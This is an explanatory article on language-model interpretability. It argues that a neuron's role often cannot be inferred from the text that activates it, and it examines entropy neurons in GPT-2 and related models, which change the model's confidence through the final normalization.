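# Language-model neurons whose role cannot be read from what activates them

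## Two ways to describe a neuron: what activates it and what it does

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most of a transformer's parameters belong to small units called neurons. To find out what a neuron is for, researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what those passages share. If the passages are all about baseball, they label the neuron "baseball".

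Such a label describes the neuron's input selectivity, the pattern of inputs that activates it. People usually want to know the neuron's role, which is the change its activity causes in later computation or in the model's output. The label is often a fair guide to the role, but not for several kinds of neuron, and the arithmetic of a single neuron shows why.

### From the residual stream to a prediction

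At every token position, a transformer carries a vector called the residual stream. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, this vector is 768 numbers long. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer then adds to it twice (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Attention heads make the first addition. Each head assigns weights, summing to one, to the current position and all earlier ones, and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) block makes the second addition, working on one position at a time. The neurons are the entries of this block's hidden layer.

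After the last layer the model normalizes the residual stream. LayerNorm, the operation in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

LayerNorm(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the result is then multiplied by learned scaling factors. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square. Both methods produce a vector of roughly the same length, regardless of the input's length. Anything that lengthens the residual stream therefore shrinks the contribution of everything else in it.

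The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the normalized vector into one score per vocabulary token, the logit (50,257 of them in GPT-2), and softmax turns logits into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

where z_w is the logit of token w and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number keeps the ranking but changes the confidence. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%; halve the logits and they get 51%, 31% and 19%. Entropy, −Σ p(w) log p(w), puts a number on this spread. In the example it rises from 0.83 to 1.02 (with natural logarithms), so the model has become less confident without changing its mind about the likeliest token.

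### The neuron equation

A neuron in GPT-2 does two things, one after the other:

activation: a = σ(w_in · x + b)

update: a × w_out

A neuron takes the dot product of its input weights w_in with x, the normalized residual stream at the neuron's position, adds a bias b, and passes the result through a nonlinear function σ. The simplest choice of σ, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero; GPT-2 uses GeLU, a smoothed version whose output can be slightly negative. The neuron then multiplies its output weights w_out by the resulting activation and adds them to the residual stream. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) explains that the input weights determine which inputs activate a neuron and the output weights determine its downstream effects.

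Nothing in the equation ties a neuron's w_out to its w_in. If someone replaced w_out with a different vector, the neuron would fire exactly as before on any fixed text, because its input comes only from earlier parts of the network. Its top-activating passages and any description written from them would stay the same, even though its role could now be the opposite of what it was.

Training might still tie a neuron's input and output weights together, since it adjusts both to serve the same predictions. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, measured the angles between these weights in 12 models. They counted two vectors as aligned when their cosine was above 0.5 and as opposed when it was below -0.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons wrote along a direction that they also detected, rising to 50% in layers 7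 to 11. By this measure, most of the model's neurons don't write along a direction they detect. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, though, and Gerstner and Schütze warn that nearly perpendicular vectors can represent very similar concepts, so the figure doesn't mean that three quarters of neurons have a role unrelated to their trigger. Some of the neurons that do write along a direction they detect are what Gerstner and Schütze call depletion neurons, which subtract that direction. Someone inferring such a neuron's role from its trigger would identify the right concept but wrongly expect the neuron to strengthen it.

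### Gated neurons

The equation above describes GPT-2 and other older models. Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen2.5 use a gated form, SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights:

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. It is close to z for large positive inputs, close to zero for large negative ones, and slightly negative for negative inputs nearer zero. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, which replaces Swish with GeLU.

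The second factor, w_in · x, can take either sign. When the gate is open and this factor is strongly negative, the activation is also strongly negative, and the neuron subtracts w_out instead of adding it. One of Gerstner and Schütze's case studies, a neuron in OLMo-7B, raises the probability of "when" if its activation is negative, for instance after the fragment "puts you on multiple webpages at", and lowers it if its activation is positive.

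Someone who collects only the most positive activations of this neuron would miss the passages where it promotes "when". The choice of the positive half is also arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out reverses the sign of every activation in a gated neuron but leaves its update the same on every input. Which inputs count as "most activating" for these neurons therefore depends partly on the signs that w_in and w_out happened to get in training.

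### Describing neurons from their top examples

For years people inspected top-activating passages by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated the job in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. The team ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 50,000 texts and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a given neuron most. GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. A second instance of GPT-4, the simulator, used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some evaluation text. The explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations.

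Most scores were low. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, where 1 would be a perfect match, and later layers did worse. Of 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000 had explanations scoring at least 0.8. In the summary published with the paper, OpenAI also acknowledges that the method explains a neuron's behaviour as a function of the input text, without covering its downstream effects. Better explanations of the same kind would not close this gap. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences. The explanation "fires on periods" would fit both equally well.

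Bills and colleagues did have a score that involved the model's output. For this ablation score they put the simulator's predicted activations into the network in place of the real ones, and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. The yardstick was the disturbance from fixing the neuron at its average. The test is stricter than correlation, since errors count for more where the neuron matters more. It is still a test of the trigger, though. The network supplies the real w_out throughout, so an explanation that predicted every activation perfectly would get full marks without a word about what the neuron does. (The team used this score sparingly in any case, because it was expensive to compute.)

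*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to the same GPT-4 explanations. The observational test checks whether the neuron fires on all and only the inputs that match the explanation. The interventional test checks whether the neuron causally carries the concept the explanation describes. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates on the first test and little or no causal effect on the second.

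Researchers still use the basic method. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, used a simplified version in which a language model summarizes the texts that activate a neuron and then predicts whether the neuron will activate in held-out text. They found neurons about as interpretable as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activity into cleaner units. Other recent work has started to take a neuron's effect on the output into account. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, built descriptions by breaking up a neuron's weight vectors, with activating examples as an aid. Their descriptions won head-to-head comparisons two to three times as often as descriptions from top-activating inputs. Arora, Wu and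 colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe what drives a group of neurons separately from which tokens the group makes more likely, because they often saw neurons with similar inputs push the output in opposite directions.

### The key-value memory view

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that an MLP block acts like a lookup table. Each neuron's w_in is a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, and its w_out is the value stored under that key, which favours the tokens likely to follow the pattern. For example, a key that matches phrases about periods of time ending in "a" might have a value that favours "while". If neurons in general worked like this, the passages that activate a neuron most would be almost enough to infer its output.

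Geva and colleagues tested both halves of the proposal on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For the keys, they sampled 160 neurons and had graduate students annotate the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most. The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the examples. This is good evidence that a neuron's top examples have something in common, though a pattern only had to appear in three of the 25 to count. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active. The average neuron therefore fires on roughly a tenth to a half of all inputs, and we can learn little about most of those from the 25 that activate it most.

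The evidence for the values is much weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each w_out by the output embedding matrix, took the highest-scoring token, and checked whether it was the token that followed in the neuron's most activating example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but agreement rose to 3.5% from layer 11 on. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, and the test doesn't count neurons that promote the right kind of word but not the exact token. Some neurons fit the theory well. One in layer 15 favours "part", and 92% of its top 50 examples continue with "part". But agreement in at most 3.5% of cases is too rare to justify generally inferring a neuron's output from what activates it. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may work in a different space from the output vocabulary, in which case the test would miss any agreement there.

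The follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), concentrated on the values. It split a neuron's effect on a token into a fixed score, the dot product of w_out with that token's embedding, and an input-dependent coefficient, the activation. The fixed scores can be used to rank the whole vocabulary without running any text. Annotators looked at the 30 top-ranked tokens for each of 120 neurons in GPT-2 and could assign 37% of those tokens to a recognizable concept, against 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. Output weights evidently carry readable information of their own, which may differ from the information in what activates the neuron.

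### Measuring what a neuron does

Two tools for studying roles recur throughout this literature. Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over some body of text, and the experimenter then looks at how the output changes. For a neuron in the last layer, the residual stream x becomes

x′ = x + (ā − a) × w_out

where a is the activation on this input and ā is the average. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, use this form. The operation removes whatever the neuron contributes by varying from one input to the next and leaves its constant contribution in place. A neuron with the same activation everywhere would therefore show no effect at all, however large its update. Setting the activation to zero would catch that neuron, but Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeros can push a network into states that it never reaches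 in normal use. They also note that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, which makes any ablation harder to interpret.

Direct logit attribution needs no intervention. It estimates how much a neuron adds to the logit of a token w by multiplying the neuron's update by the unembedding:

contribution to z_w ≈ a × (w_out · u_w) / s

Here u_w is the column of W_U for token w, and s is the scale by which the final normalization divides. The formula omits LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean and its learned factors, which analysts usually fold into the weights beforehand. It is approximate because s depends on the whole residual stream, including this neuron's update. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) gives the standard remedy of holding s at the value it had when the model processed the text. The final normalization then becomes linear, and the contributions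 of all components add up to approximately the full logit.

But the estimate leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing s, and entropy neurons act mostly this way. It also leaves out effects that pass through later layers, which can be large for neurons early in the network. When Arora and colleagues looked for the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction in Llama 3.1 8B, it was at an earlier token position more than half the time.

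### Three ways the inference can fail

Sometimes a neuron's trigger is clear but suggests the wrong effect. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 that lower the probability of a particular set of tokens, such as years, but fire far more often when the next token belongs to that set. Anyone who looked at the passages that most activate such a neuron would see text about to continue with a year such as "1970", and would write "predicts years". That explanation could score very well because it predicts the activations. This is the most serious problem for the method, since neither the activations nor the score would reveal the error.

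In other cases, a neuron has a diffuse trigger but a precise effect. It is active to some degree on all sorts of text, its top 20 passages have no obvious theme, and the explanation scores near zero. Its w_out may still do one definite thing, such as making every prediction less confident, so these results don't show that the neuron is noise or a jumble of unrelated functions. Diffuse triggers are probably common. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart, firing on the same inputs, in the other models. For the rest, the input to σ usually followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, without the rare high peaks expected from a detector of something specific. Such a neuron could still respond to a pattern that nobody has thought to look for, but its top examples provide little evidence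 of what that pattern might be.

Finally, some neurons never fire on any text in the test set, so they have no top examples to read. A ReLU neuron that doesn't fire outputs exactly zero, so it has no role on that text, even if its output weights suggest one. With GeLU or a gated activation, the output is rarely exactly zero, so whether a neuron "never fires" depends on the chosen threshold. In both cases, a different corpus might contain text that activates the neuron.

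## Entropy neurons: changing confidence without changing the predicted token

Entropy neurons are the clearest known example of neurons that act by changing the normalization scale, an effect that direct logit attribution misses. They sit in or just before a model's last layer and change how confident the model is about the next token, while leaving the ranking of candidate tokens almost unchanged. Researchers found them by looking at their weights instead of the text that activates them, and the first people to describe them did not know what the neurons did.

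### Large weights with almost no effect on the logits

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, came across neurons of this kind while building a tool that draws a model's computation as a graph and labels each neuron with the token its output weights favour most. They ran GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, on 100 prompts about simple facts, all of which the model completed correctly. Each of the last six layers had at least one neuron that ranked among the layer's 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors, which would normally suggest a large effect. But when Katz and Belinkov multiplied the vectors by the unembedding and applied softmax, the distributions were closer to uniform than those of other neurons, so the neurons hardly seemed to favour any token over another. The tokens they did favour were often function words,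 which were never correct answers to these prompts.

Almost any prompt activates these neurons, at least within this narrow set, and their output weights point to no particular topic, so neither reveals much about their role. Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and suggested that they might add a sort of constant bias to the residual stream. They ran no interventions, so this was a guess from weights and activation frequencies. They did notice that a few entries of the output vectors were far larger than the rest, which hinted that the neurons mattered. These entries feed what earlier researchers had called rogue dimensions, a handful of positions in the residual stream with extreme values. Removing those dimensions makes models perform much worse.

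Gurnee and colleagues found similar neurons in a different way. They looked through the neurons with the largest weights, reasoning that these were probably useful for something. GPT-2 models train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. A weight can stay large only if the training signal keeps counteracting the decay, which happens only when the weight helps prediction.

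Most of the high-norm neurons mainly responded to the BOS token. The neuron with the 15th largest norm was L23.945, meaning neuron 945 in layer 23, the last layer. (The model was a replication of GPT-2 Medium, so its neuron numbers don't correspond to those in OpenAI's version.) L23.945's direct effects on the logits of different tokens had the lowest variance of any neuron in the model. It changed every token's logit by nearly the same amount, and softmax cancels any change shared by all tokens.

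This is odd for a neuron in the last layer. A neuron in an earlier layer might have no direct effect on the logits but still pass information to later attention heads and MLP blocks. Only the final normalization and the unembedding come after L23.945. If the neuron had no useful effect on the output, weight decay should have shrunk its weights. Since its effect through the unembedding is tiny, it must affect the output mainly through the normalization.

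### How a longer residual stream lowers confidence

Suppose x is the residual stream just before the final normalization and s is the scale by which the normalization divides. Leaving out the subtraction of the mean and the learned factors, as before, the logits are

z = W_U x / s

A final-layer neuron adds a × w_out to x, where a is its activation. The logits become

z′ = (W_U x + a × W_U w_out) / s′

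where s′ is the scale of the new, altered vector. For most neurons the second term in the brackets is what counts, because it raises some tokens and lowers others. For an entropy neuron, that term is close to zero. Its output lies in the effective null space of the unembedding, the set of directions that W_U maps almost to zero. What remains is

z′ ≈ (s / s′) × z

If the neuron lengthens the residual stream, s′ is larger than s and every logit shrinks by the same factor, which lowers the model's confidence without changing the ranking of tokens.

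If three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, the top token has a probability of 0.87 and the entropy is 0.44 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). Suppose a neuron then adds a vector that lies in the null space, is perpendicular to the residual stream and is √3 times as long. By Pythagoras, the residual stream becomes √(1 + 3) = 2 times as long. This doubles the scale, which halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0. The top token's probability drops to 0.67 and the entropy rises to 0.83 nats, but the tokens stay in the same order.

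The same calculation for shorter vectors shows why an entropy neuron might need large weights:

| Length of added vector, relative to the residual stream | Scale multiplied by | Probability of top token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| √3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Adding a perpendicular vector one tenth as long as the residual stream lengthens the stream by only half a percent, which doesn't visibly change the probabilities. The effect grows with the square of the added vector's length, so a neuron that works this way has to write a large vector to change the probabilities noticeably.

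Gurnee and colleagues compare the effect to raising the temperature, a setting that divides all the logits by a chosen number before the model samples a token. In the example, the neuron has the same effect as a temperature of 2. A user normally picks one temperature for a whole text, but a neuron's activation can change at every token.

The example assumes that the added vector is perpendicular to what is already in the residual stream. In general the new squared length is

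‖x + a × w_out‖² = ‖x‖² + 2a (x · w_out) + a² ‖w_out‖²

and the middle term can have either sign. Suppose x already points partly along w_out, with a cosine of 0.5 between them. Adding a vector one tenth as long as x now increases the length by about 5%, ten times as much as in the perpendicular case. If the cosine is −0.5, the same addition shortens x by about 5%, which makes the model more confident. So an identical update can lower or raise confidence depending on what earlier parts of the network have written. A neuron's output weights, taken alone, don't settle which it will be.

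### Fixing the neuron's activation

To check that L23.945 works through the normalization, Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at a range of values and recorded the effect on the output. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding any in the top tenth by weight norm or the bottom tenth by logit variance.

Raising the activation of L23.945 dramatically increased the final normalization scale and the entropy of the prediction. The rank of the true next token stayed mostly the same. The loss (the negative log probability the model gave to the true next token) could go up or down, depending on whether the model had initially been too confident or not confident enough. The random neurons did not produce this pattern.

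They also found a neuron one layer earlier, L22.2882, whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886). Raising its activation lowered the normalization scale and the average entropy, so Gurnee and colleagues call it an anti-entropy neuron. Their replication of GPT-2 Small contained an even more dramatic pair. By the formula above, a vector can shorten the residual stream only by cancelling part of what is there. If L22.2882 acts mainly through its own output, the residual stream must therefore usually have a component along the direction that L23.945 writes to. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may maintain one or more directions that represent its overall uncertainty. They didn't establish this, though, and since L22.2882 is in the second-to-last layer, some of its effect could pass through neurons in the last one.

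This experiment shows what L23.945 can do when someone sets its activation by hand, but not that the neuron's ordinary variation has the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the model might not use these neurons as a general way of handling uncertainty. They also saw cases where raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, and concluded that the true mechanism may be more complicated. The middle term in the formula might explain these cases. If the residual stream points partly away from w_out, for example because the opposed neuron has just been active, a moderate increase in activation would shorten the residual stream vector. They did not test this explanation.

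### Directions that barely reach the logits

L23.945 also raises the question of how a long vector in the residual stream could leave all the logits nearly unchanged after the unembedding. This is surprising because GPT-2 Small has 50,257 logits, and one would expect every direction to change at least some of them. Stolfo and colleagues investigated this question.

They began by measuring the property that had made L23.945 stand out. For each neuron in the last layer they computed

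LogitVar(w_out) = Var_t [ (u_t · w_out) / (‖u_t‖ × ‖w_out‖) ]

where u_t is the unembedding vector for token t and the variance runs over the vocabulary. The quantity in brackets is the cosine between the neuron's output and the token's unembedding vector. Dividing by both lengths means that neither a neuron's large weights nor a token's long vector can inflate the score. LogitVar therefore measures how selective the neuron is among tokens, whatever its strength. A small group of neurons in GPT-2 Small combined a very low LogitVar with a large weight norm, and Stolfo and colleagues selected six of them as entropy neurons.

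They then took the singular value decomposition of the unembedding:

W_U = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are 768 mutually perpendicular directions in the residual stream. Each has a singular value, listed in Σ, which measures how much the unembedding scales vectors in that direction when it maps them to logits. A vector of length 1 along a direction with singular value 10 changes the logits by a vector of length 10. If the singular value is 0.01, the change has a length of only 0.01, spread over 50,257 tokens.

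Stolfo and colleagues sorted the singular values in descending order and found a sharp drop to nearly zero around index 755. The dozen or so directions after the drop, under 2% of the total, have almost no influence on the logits. They form the effective null space, called "effective" because their singular values are very small but not exactly zero. All six entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively to these directions.

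Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in the model's capacity to represent differences between tokens. That is true of the final step, but earlier layers can still use the same directions to pass information to each other, because their neurons and attention heads read the residual stream through their own weights.

This gives a second way to find entropy neurons. Let V₀ contain the k directions with the smallest singular values. The fraction of a neuron's output norm that lies in the effective null space is

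ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w_out‖ / ‖w_out‖

ρ runs from 0 to 1. For GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues set k to 12. A vector in a random direction would then have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125, so a ρ near 1 is far above what chance would produce.

The choice of k partly depends on judgement, because "nearly zero" has no precise boundary. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) also placed the boundary at a drop in the singular values, but counted 40 null-space dimensions in GPT-2. A larger k makes it easier for a neuron to score highly. With 40 dimensions, even a random vector would have a ρ of about 0.23. The choice of k matters little for neurons that lie almost wholly in the bottom dozen directions, but it could change whether borderline ones count as entropy neurons, so ρ values from different papers aren't directly comparable.

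### Separating the two routes to the output

A neuron in the last layer can affect the prediction by raising or lowering particular logits through the unembedding, or by changing the normalization scale. Stolfo and colleagues separated these two effects with a mean-ablation experiment. The experiment started from the activations that ordinary text produces, so it also addressed the gap left by Gurnee and colleagues.

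Let x′ be the final residual stream after replacing the neuron's activation with its average, and let s′ be the scale that goes with it. The total effect is the average absolute change in the loss when everything is free to respond:

TE = average of | loss(x, s) − loss(x′, s′) |

For the direct effect, they made the same replacement but kept the scale at its original value:

DE = average of | loss(x, s) − loss(x′, s) |

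If a neuron acts only by raising or lowering particular logits, its total and direct effects should be nearly the same. If it acts only through the scale, its direct effect should be close to zero.

The experiment measured total and direct effects on 25,600 tokens of web text for the six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small. The two effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons. They differed substantially for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

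Stolfo and colleagues picked the six neurons for their low LogitVar, so a fairly small direct effect was to be expected. The total effect is more informative, because the selection did not guarantee that varying these neurons would change the loss by much more than the direct route could explain. The random neurons are an imperfect control because most of them have ordinary weight norms, and any neuron that writes a long enough vector will change the scale to some extent. A comparison with neurons of equally large norm but ordinary LogitVar would have separated the effects of norm and LogitVar more cleanly.

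A further analysis partly makes up for this. For every neuron in the last layer, Stolfo and colleagues compared ρ with 1 − DE/TE, which they treat as the fraction of the neuron's effect that goes through the normalization. The neurons with the highest ρ had the largest fractions. They used this ratio instead of measuring the scale's effect directly because a neuron that strongly boosts one token might also change the scale a lot, and they wanted to identify neurons whose direct effect is small. The ratio isn't a true fraction, because DE and TE are both averages of absolute changes. The direct effect and the effect through the normalization therefore don't have to sum to the total, and if they change the loss in opposite directions, the direct effect can be larger than the total.

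The experiment is also evidence against a constant bias, because mean ablation would have had no effect on neurons that added the same vector everywhere. But Katz and Belinkov chose their neurons by how often they were highly active, while the later groups chose theirs by weights, so the two sets may overlap only partly. Some of the original regularization neurons could still act more like a constant bias.

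Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm. They counted the 40 lowest of its 4,096 directions as the null space. A distinct group of last-layer neurons wrote mainly to those directions and acted largely through the normalization. On 4,000 tokens, ablating neurons in this group changed the entropy of the output considerably but rarely changed which token was most likely. The top token can still change because the logits shrink by exactly the same factor only if the neuron's output lies entirely in a true null space. In practice, a small direct effect on the logits can swap two nearly tied tokens.

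### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons depend on the normalization, they should stop working in a model without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2.

They needed to remove LayerNorm's division by each vector's own standard deviation, so they replaced this number with a constant, the average standard deviation at the moment of removal. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they removed the normalizations one at a time while training the model further on web text. They started with those before the MLP blocks, then removed those before the attention heads, and finally the one before the unembedding. They also added a training penalty that encouraged the residual stream to have a similar standard deviation at every position. For GPT-2 Medium, the process took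 500 training steps. As a control, they trained a second copy for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in place.

The resulting models work almost as well as the originals. On a filtered set of varied texts, GPT-2 Medium's loss rose from 2.539 to 2.635. Direct logit attribution becomes exact in these models because the final scale no longer depends on the text.

Baroni and colleagues ranked the last-layer neurons by weight norm divided by LogitVar, and neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 ranked highest in all three versions of GPT-2 Medium. They then mean-ablated each of these neurons over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. In the original model, each ablation increased the loss, and ablating neuron 3144 increased it the most. The effects were smaller in the control and disappeared in the model without LayerNorm.

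Some of this follows from the algebra, because a vector in the null space cannot reach the logits once a constant replaces the scale. The experiment also adds to the mediation analysis by showing that whatever these neurons write outside the null space is too small to matter for the loss. In the control, further training alone weakened the three neurons but did not disable them, perhaps because it made the effective null space slightly smaller.

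The three neurons kept their large weights and low LogitVar after the normalization was removed, and their output vectors still pointed mostly into the null space. Presumably 500 steps were too few for weight decay to shrink the weights. A researcher looking only at these weights would identify the same entropy neurons in both models, but in the model without normalization they do nothing. Even a complete description of a neuron's own weights may therefore not reveal its role, because the role also depends on how later components use the neuron's output.

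Ablating all three neurons together in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by a little over 3% but changed the loss by only about 0.1%, which fits the idea that these neurons mainly adjust confidence. Ablating them in the model without LayerNorm changed neither the entropy nor the loss.

### Do missing entropy neurons make the model overconfident?

The models without LayerNorm were also more confident than the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rose to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues give the original model's error as 0.0019, which is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019 because their 95% confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. If so, removing LayerNorm slightly less than doubled the calibration error, rather than increasing it eighteenfold.

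Losing its entropy neurons seems to explain only part of why the model became overconfident. Removing LayerNorm lowered average entropy by about 11.5%, while ablating the top three entropy neurons in the original model lowered it by just over 3%. Other, weaker entropy neurons might account for some of the difference.

Baroni and colleagues make the same point with GPT-2 Small. They ablated the top three entropy neurons in the control model, which still has LayerNorm. Its entropy then matched that of the model without LayerNorm, at about 2.785. If the effect of entropy neurons were the only difference between the two models, their losses should have matched too, but they still differed by about 0.06, or 2%. They conclude that the overconfidence has more complex causes. They suggest that attention heads and MLP blocks may now have to deal with inputs of varying size, which could interfere with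 any role they play in handling uncertainty. Removing LayerNorm also changes other behaviour, including how much attention goes to the first token.

GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four models, fits the simple explanation least well. Its average entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.358 in the control and 2.381 without LayerNorm, so extra training alone raised confidence more than extra training combined with removing LayerNorm. Calibration error rose slightly without LayerNorm, from 0.022 to 0.025, and stayed at 0.022 in the control.

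The entropy neurons in GPT-2 XL may also behave differently. Baroni and colleagues write that ablating the top three made the original model more confident "rather than" less, and present this as a difference from the smaller models. But ablation lowered entropy in GPT-2 Medium, which also means more confidence. One of the two statements must have the direction wrong, and it isn't clear from the paper whether the XL neurons raise or lower confidence.

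### Differences between models

The mechanism's strength varies across models. Stolfo and colleagues repeated their analysis on GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models (an open family built for research), Microsoft's Phi-2 and Google's Gemma 2B. All of them had some last-layer neurons that wrote mainly to the effective null space. By the 1 − DE/TE measure, the normalization accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

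At 30% to 40%, the direct effect is still well over half as large as the total, so these neurons must also be raising or lowering the logits of particular tokens. Direct logit attribution would capture much of what they do. The label "entropy neuron" fits the first three models well but describes only part of what these neurons do in the other two families.

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that details of architecture and training are responsible for the effective null space, and they tested one candidate, dropout. Dropout randomly sets some values to zero during training, which encourages a model to store information redundantly. This redundancy could leave some directions in the residual stream with no unique information for the unembedding to use. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether dropout was applied to the residual stream during training. The version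 with dropout generally had lower singular values in its unembedding matrix, and the gap was widest for roughly the ten smallest. Dropout therefore seems to enlarge the effective null space.

Stolfo and colleagues propose that dropout also produces more or stronger entropy neurons, but they did not test this in their comparison. It would fit some of the other evidence, since the GPT-2 replications that Gurnee and colleagues studied were trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 and their standard Pythia 160M was trained with none. But dropout can't be a requirement if Pythia models have even weak entropy neurons without it, and a comparison of two versions of one small model is limited evidence.

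Tighidet and colleagues looked for entropy neurons in five models using LogitVar and ρ. They selected very few, including 12 of the 8,192 last-layer neurons in Phi-1.5 and about 0.07% of those in Llama-3-8B. The selected neurons had large weights in GPT-2, as expected, but in Llama-3-8B their weight norms were low compared with those of other neurons, so the researchers dropped large norm as a criterion.

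The weight-decay argument that made L23.945 interesting does not apply to low-norm neurons, since a small neuron with no visible effect may simply be unimportant. Such neurons could still work through the normalization. A very large activation can make up for small weights, and if the residual stream already points partly along the neuron's direction, even a short update can change its length noticeably. Tighidet and colleagues found that ablating the selected neurons slightly changed how often the models repeated false statements from the prompt. But they did not separate the direct effect from the effect through the normalization, so it remains unclear whether the neurons in Llama-3-8B are entropy neurons in the same sense as those in GPT-2.

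Llama-3-8B also has gated neurons, whose activations can be strongly negative. When a neuron's direction is perpendicular to the residual stream, positive and negative activations of the same size lengthen the stream equally. Such a neuron could therefore have the same effect on confidence in two passages at opposite ends of its activation range, but a list of its most positive activations would include only one of them.

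Llama-3-8B, released in 2024, is the newest model in any of these studies and, at 8 billion parameters, among the largest. The studies provide good evidence for the mechanism in GPT-2 and reasonable evidence in LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but they don't establish how much models from 2025 and 2026 rely on it.

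## When entropy neurons fire and what follows

In GPT-2 Small, at least, the activity of entropy neurons rises and falls from token to token, and researchers have traced part of this variation to particular attention heads. Such neurons can still be active most of the time. Those that Katz and Belinkov found ranked among the most active in their layer on more than 85% of prompts. Knowing what triggers an entropy neuron may not help anyone work out its role.

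### One neuron on ordinary text

Neuron 11.2378 (number 2378 in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 Small) is one of the strongest of the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues selected. To see what it contributes on web text, they used a variant of mean ablation called clipping, which sets the neuron's activation to its average only when it exceeds that average. They then compared the loss on each token with and without clipping.

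The bursts slightly increased the loss on tokens that the model already predicted well, and they reduced the spikes in loss where the model was confident and wrong. In one passage, the model confidently predicts "otherapy" after the token "Mes", as in "mesotherapy", but the text continues differently. The neuron is active at that point and reduces the spike. Clipping the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, 31.3228, gave the same pattern.

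Stolfo and colleagues describe this as hedging, and a small calculation shows why training might produce it. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the favourite's logit is higher by 6. The loss is about 0.002 if the favourite is right and 6.0 if it is wrong. Shrinking both logits by a quarter narrows the gap to 4.5, and the losses become 0.011 and 4.5. Hedging therefore raises the loss on a correct prediction by less than 0.01 and lowers the loss on a wrong one by about 1.5, so it reduces the average loss if the favourite is wrong more than about once in 175 predictions.

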